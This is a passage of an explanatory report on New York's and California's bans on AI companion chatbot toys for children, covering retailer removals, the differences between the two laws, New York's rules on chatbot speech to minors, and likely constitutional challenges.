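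eBay's policy is simpler. It prohibits toys "designed or advertised for children" that connect to a companion chatbot, according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. The word "advertised" should catch a plush bunny with "3+" in its title, whatever its age setting says. The word "companion" could create the same gap as in New York's law if eBay reads it narrowly.

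Franz credited the letter and said it showed that parents and advocates "have the power" to resist the companies. The letter probably helped, since Amazon acted nine days later. But PIRG's tests, NBC's investigation and the new state laws also put pressure on Amazon in the same few weeks. Amazon would have had to stop many of these sales in California on January 1 anyway. The laws can't fully explain its decision, because it also removed toys in Canada, where neither state's law applies.

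The removals reached shoppers across the country before Christmas, which New York's law couldn't do. But they are easier to reverse or avoid than the law. Amazon can approve a brand at any time without explaining why, and a company removed from Amazon can sell from its own website. A New York shop can't escape the ban by changing its policy, although the attorney general may have trouble collecting a penalty from it.

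### Buying a toy before the ban

New Yorkers can legally buy a chatbot toy through February 21, 2027, and keep using it afterward. Prices could fall for a few weeks before the ban starts, because shops in New York have to sell their stock or move it out of the state by then.

Hochul told parents to look beyond the packaging and find out how a toy uses AI, what information the AI collects and whether it can hold open-ended conversations. The last is probably the easiest to check, since makers often advertise unlimited conversation. Finding out what data a toy collects is much harder. Even PIRG's researchers, who examine toys professionally, couldn't find a privacy policy for Kumma in 2025.

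As an alternative, officials also advised parents at the signing to play with their children in a way that "stretches their imagination", according to the headline of TechRadar's *‘There are toys out there that could be harmful to your children’*. In its 2026 report, PIRG told shoppers to avoid toys "powered by artificial intelligence", Tangermann reported.

Buyers also run the risk that a chatbot toy will stop talking because its maker has shut down the servers. Several small companies have just lost their place on Amazon and eBay during the busiest shopping weeks of the year, and New York's law doesn't require them to keep the service running or to refund families if they close. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to offer refunds to existing buyers, but neither company's public statement mentions refunds.

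## Other state and federal rules, and possible court challenges

California banned chatbot toys more than two months before New York did. California's law starts sooner, covers older children and lets injured families sue. New York also has two broader laws on AI companions, and the October 2026 law will restrict what many toys outside the ban can say to a child. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have challenged New York's toy ban in court, but a toy company would have a serious free speech argument.

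### California's ban

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 867, on September 10, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). The state Senate had passed it unanimously, and only one Assembly member voted no. The law ends on January 1, 2031. Its text gives no start date, so it follows the state's general rule and takes effect on the first January 1 at least 90 days after enactment. "Urgency" laws can start at once, but the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026) lists this bill as non-urgent. The 90 days end on December 9, so the ban starts on January 1, 2027.

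Senator Steve Padilla's first draft of the California Senate bill, *An act to add and repeal Chapter 22.6.5* (2025), covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, as New York's law does. He raised the limit to under 18 in February 2026, and the Assembly lowered it to under 16 on August 27, four days before the final votes.

The official analyses don't explain the last change, but it may have made the bill easier for Newsom to sign. In 2025 he vetoed a bill on children's use of companion chatbots because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors, and he wrote that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely.

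| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Age the toy is for | 12 or younger | Under 16 |
| Companion chatbot | Designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted about emotions and discussing personal matters | Gives human-like replies and is capable of meeting a user's social needs |
| Forbidden acts | Making, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing, selling | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale or exchange, offering to retailers |
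| Who can sue under the law | The attorney general | Anyone whom a violation injures |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Start | February 22, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| End | February 22, 2032 | January 1, 2031 |

California's definition of a companion chatbot is easier to meet than New York's. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the final text, which defines a companion chatbot by what it is "capable of" rather than what its maker designed it to do, and doesn't require it to ask about emotions. A toy bear that remembers a boy's name and favorite stories, and chats with him every night without asking how he feels, is probably legal in New York and illegal in California.

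A toy that forgets everything between sessions might escape both bans. California's definition of a companion chatbot mentions "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", which is hard to do without memory. But the word "including" precedes that phrase, so the state could argue that a lasting relationship is only one example of how a chatbot meets social needs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) treats even general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots.

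California's definition of a toy is also broader, covering any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. A seller's advertisement can therefore make a product a toy, whatever the manufacturer intended. The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, complained in the spring that it could cover products that aren't mainly toys. Lawmakers later added the word "physical", which excludes an app sold on its own. They did not add "primarily", which would have addressed more of the complaint.

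New York's and California's lists of forbidden acts differ less. New York forbids distributing chatbot toys, so a company that handed them out free at a fair would probably break the law there. California's list doesn't include giving toys away.

### Who can enforce California's ban

Lawmakers put the California ban in the state's 2025 companion chatbot law, so that law's right to sue also applies to toys. Suppose a mother in Fresno buys a banned chatbot bear for $99 in March 2027. She could sue the shop for $1,000 plus her lawyer's fees, and few lawyers would take the case without the fees. She would first have to show an "injury in fact". The money she spent might count, but a court could require more if the bear worked as advertised and did not harm her child.

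California's ban applies to every "person", so a shop can't defend itself by saying that it isn't an operator. The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to punish only shops that "knowingly" sold a banned toy, but the final text omits that word. A shop owner who didn't know that a plush rabbit contained a companion chatbot could therefore lose a lawsuit. New York's law also lacks a "knowingly" requirement, but shops there can at least dispute whether the attorney general can penalize them.

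Private lawsuits work badly before anyone has bought a toy, because nobody has been injured yet. In an estimate reproduced by CalMatters, California's Department of Justice told lawmakers that it expected to investigate and prosecute violations itself. The work would require four staff, at a cost of up to $850,000 a year, and would depend on new funding. The money would come from a fund for cases under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 each time a business breaks another law.

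California's law, SB 867, doesn't order a study either. It contains only the definitions and the ban, although *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the four years as time for lawmakers to modernize the rules.

### A companion toy for 14-year-olds

The two states would treat a toy for young teenagers very differently. Suppose a company makes a robot pet for 14-year-olds. A girl tells it that she has fallen out with her best friend, and the next day it asks whether she is still upset.

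California bans shops from selling this robot from January 1, 2027, through the end of 2030. The ban applies because the robot is a physical product for play by someone under 16 and clearly can meet a user's social needs.

New York's toy ban doesn't apply because the maker didn't intend the robot for children aged 12 or younger. The company should still be careful with the age label on the box. "Ages 12 and up" would include 12-year-olds, and the attorney general could use it as evidence that the robot is a children's toy.

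A shop in Albany can therefore sell the robot, but the company can't let it talk to a 14-year-old in the same way. New York's October law bars the robot's question about the friend both because it is an unprompted question about the girl's emotions and because it uses personal information from an earlier session. The company could offer the full companion to users an age check identifies as adults, but that would do little for its business because it sells toys to teenagers.

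### What New York's chatbot laws require of other toys

New York's 2025 AI companion law gives little protection to children whose toys fall outside the ban. Both laws define an AI companion the same way, so a maker that redesigns its chatbot to avoid one law avoids the other too. The 2025 law still applies to companion toys made for teenagers and to toys that families buy before February 22.

Companies that run those toys must give the law's regular reminders and direct users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. These duties suit a 15-year-old much better than a four-year-old, because few small children talk to a toy for the three hours it takes to trigger a second reminder, and a crisis hotline is no help to those who can't use a phone.

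The October 2026 law will have far more effect, because its definition covers nearly every toy that uses a large language model. A company must treat each user as a minor unless an age check shows otherwise. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies have to offer several ways of checking, including one that doesn't rely on government identification. For a minor, the law prohibits a chatbot from:

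- suggesting that it is alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- implying that it has a personal relationship with the child;
- giving personal opinions, making emotional appeals or using flattery;
- asking about the child's emotions when the child hasn't raised them;
- using personal information that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before; and
- encouraging the child to keep secrets or avoid other people.

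It also bars sexually explicit replies and encouragement of self-harm or drug use. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can add to the list of prohibited features by regulation.

A strict reading of these rules would make it hard for a toy to play a character. A plush rabbit that says "I'm Clover, and I live under the old oak tree" suggests it is a living creature. "Triceratops is my favorite" is a personal opinion, and "You're so clever!" is flattery. Any of these lines would be ordinary in a picture book. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can narrow the rules through regulations, and she would have good reason to start with pretend play.

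Lawmakers softened parts of the bill. The January draft on the New York State Senate's website would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" and would have let injured people sue. Neither provision is in the final law. The final rule on flattery is stricter than the draft's, which barred flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety.

The October law exempts chatbots that a company offers solely for research or technical assistance and that can't respond on other topics, which could include some toys. A talking globe that answers only geography questions might qualify, but it wouldn't if it could also talk with a child about a bad day.

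The law applies to companies that provide these features, so it also covers toys already in people's homes. From January 1, makers will have to change how their companion toys talk to children in New York, which they can do from their own servers. For example, a toy rabbit that used to ask a girl about her swimming lessons may no longer remember them. Lawmakers wanted this change, but if it happens suddenly it could upset a child who thinks of the rabbit as a friend, and the law doesn't require the company to warn her parents.

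Shops can still sell companion toys in New York for the first seven weeks of 2027, even though the toys won't be allowed to act like a child's companion. The October law also has no end date, so if the toy ban expires in 2032, companies could sell chatbot toys again, but it would still be illegal to operate one that acts like a child's best friend.

### Proposals in other states and Congress

Other proposals have made less progress. Maryland's bill on safety assessments for AI toys died in 2026. Pluribus News reported in June that a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill on AI toys, but there is no sign that it has passed. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

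The same deadline applies to the GUARD Act, a broader bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would stop companies from providing AI companions to minors, which could affect toys even though the bill isn't specifically about them.

A growing number of states had passed general rules on companion chatbots in 2026 by June, according to the *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) from The Genius of Play, a website run by the Toy Association. Levy reports that in September California enacted another law, which requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit. Gluck expects that other states could copy California's or New York's approach when their legislatures return in 2027.

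The European Union has chosen to regulate the toys rather than ban them. From August 2030, its new toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to assess a toy's risks before selling it, including risks to children's mental health if the toy has digital features. This gives careful companies a way to sell their toys, which neither American ban does, but it also leaves much of the judgment to the manufacturers.

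### Is a toy's talk protected speech?

A maker that sells companion toys in New York could sue before February 22, without waiting for a penalty, and ask a federal judge to suspend the ban during the case. California's law raises most of the same issues and takes effect first, so judges there may have to consider them sooner.

The First Amendment is toy makers' best argument against the ban. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech and that children also have a right to receive speech. It found that the psychological studies California relied on showed at most that violent games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it.

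The case is uncomfortably similar to New York's. Here too, a state has banned the sale of an interactive product to children because of what it might do to their minds, and the evidence on emotional attachment is more limited than the research on video games was.

New York could answer that nobody is speaking when a chatbot toy talks, because no person chose its words the way writers and artists choose what goes into a video game. The Supreme Court hasn't settled this. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the First Amendment protects a decision that a company has left to an AI system. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat the output of the chatbot app Character.AI as speech. But the judge let the app's maker rely on its users' right to receive speech, an argument a toy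 maker could also try.

A maker could also point to the instructions its staff wrote. If an employee gave a toy rabbit its name, manners and sense of humor, a person did some of the expressive work. But if the company tells one court that the rabbit's replies are the company's own speech, it will find it harder to deny responsibility in another court for a dangerous reply.

### Is the ban about products or content?

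New York's better defense is that the ban regulates a product. States can ban dangerous toys, and a product rule doesn't become unconstitutional just because the product can talk. The ban applies whatever opinions a companion toy expresses, and companies can express the same ideas in a book, a cartoon or a doll with recorded lines.

The law's definition of an AI companion weakens this answer. A toy meets the definition partly because it asks about emotions and talks about "matters personal to the user". A company could argue that the law regulates content, because it allows a toy bear to discuss volcanoes but not feelings. The state would reply that the law describes how a machine imitates a relationship, and that asking about feelings is part of how it does this. Both descriptions are fair, and the case could depend on which one the judge accepts.

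New York will probably win if the judge treats the ban as a product regulation that only incidentally affects speech. The state also has a good chance if the judge decides that the ban restricts speech regardless of its content. It would then have to show that the ban serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied to the federal law forcing a sale or shutdown of TikTok, and upheld the law.

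A law that restricts speech based on its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would protect children nearly as well. The state could easily defend a ban on toys that talk to children about sex, because states have long had the power to keep sexually explicit material from minors. But New York's ban also covers companion toys that don't discuss sex.

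The October law would then become a problem for the state, because a company could argue that New York has already adopted a less restrictive rule, which stops a toy from acting as a friend but leaves it on sale. The state could answer that the October law can't replace a ban because it depends on controlling replies that nobody can check in advance. PIRG's tests support that answer, since several toys said things their makers had tried to prevent.

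The October law might be even easier to challenge in court, because it lists types of statement, such as opinions and flattery, that a chatbot can't make to a minor. If a court struck it down, New York would lose the rule that limits redesigned toys, but it might have a stronger argument for the toy ban, because the alternative to the ban would be gone.

The winner of a court challenge is hard to predict. The state has the better case if judges think of a chatbot toy as a device, while the company does if they think of it as a new kind of video game. A proper study of the toys would have helped the state under either view, but lawmakers removed the study from the bill.

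### Interstate commerce

A company could also argue that the ban unconstitutionally restricts trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read this as a limit on state laws that favor local businesses or burden trade between states far more than they help the public.

New York's ban doesn't favor local businesses, because it applies to chatbot toys from anywhere and also stops New York companies from making them for customers in other states.

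The ban also burdens businesses in other states less than a law that the Supreme Court has upheld. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Those farmers had to change their barns or give up the California market, while an online toy seller only has to stop shipping certain products to New York addresses.

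New York would be more vulnerable to a court challenge if it tried to penalize a sale made entirely outside the state. The toy ban seems to avoid this problem because the text the State Assembly passed applies only to acts "in this state". California's law doesn't contain those words, but courts normally assume that a state law applies only within that state.

### Toy safety and privacy law

Under the rule of preemption, a federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Challengers could use preemption to defeat the ban without making any argument about speech, but no current federal law seems to conflict with the ban.

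When a federal safety standard covers a particular risk of injury from a product, states generally can't set a different standard for the same risk. The federal toy standard covers dangers such as small parts, sharp edges and batteries. A company could claim that the standard is meant to be a complete set of rules for toys, but it doesn't cover what a toy says or whether a child becomes attached to it.

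That could change if ASTM, the private standards body that writes most of the federal standard, added a section on chatbots. An ASTM revision normally becomes federal law unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects, so toy makers could argue that the new section replaced the state bans. They would still have to show that it dealt with the same risk. A limit on dangerous advice, for example, wouldn't obviously override a law meant to prevent emotional dependence.

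COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, blocks state liability that is inconsistent with its rules. A toy maker might argue that New York's ban is inconsistent because Congress decided to allow connected toys when parents consent. This argument is weak because COPPA controls how companies collect children's data and doesn't give them a right to sell the toys that collect it. In a 2022 case against Google, a federal appeals court also held that states can enforce their own laws alongside COPPA if those laws don't contradict it.

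### The December 2025 executive order

Levy notes that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

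An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a judge that New York's ban violates the Constitution or an existing federal law, so its arguments would be much like those of a toy company challenging the ban.

The order asks the president's advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but exempt otherwise lawful state protections for children. The order's instructions to the task force don't contain the same exemption. The Justice Department could therefore sue over the toy ban without disobeying the order, though it would be challenging the type of law that the president said Congress should leave alone.

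Congress could override the ban. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because of concerns about children. A future federal law might well keep an exception for child safety, but New York would still have to show that its sales ban fits the exception's wording.
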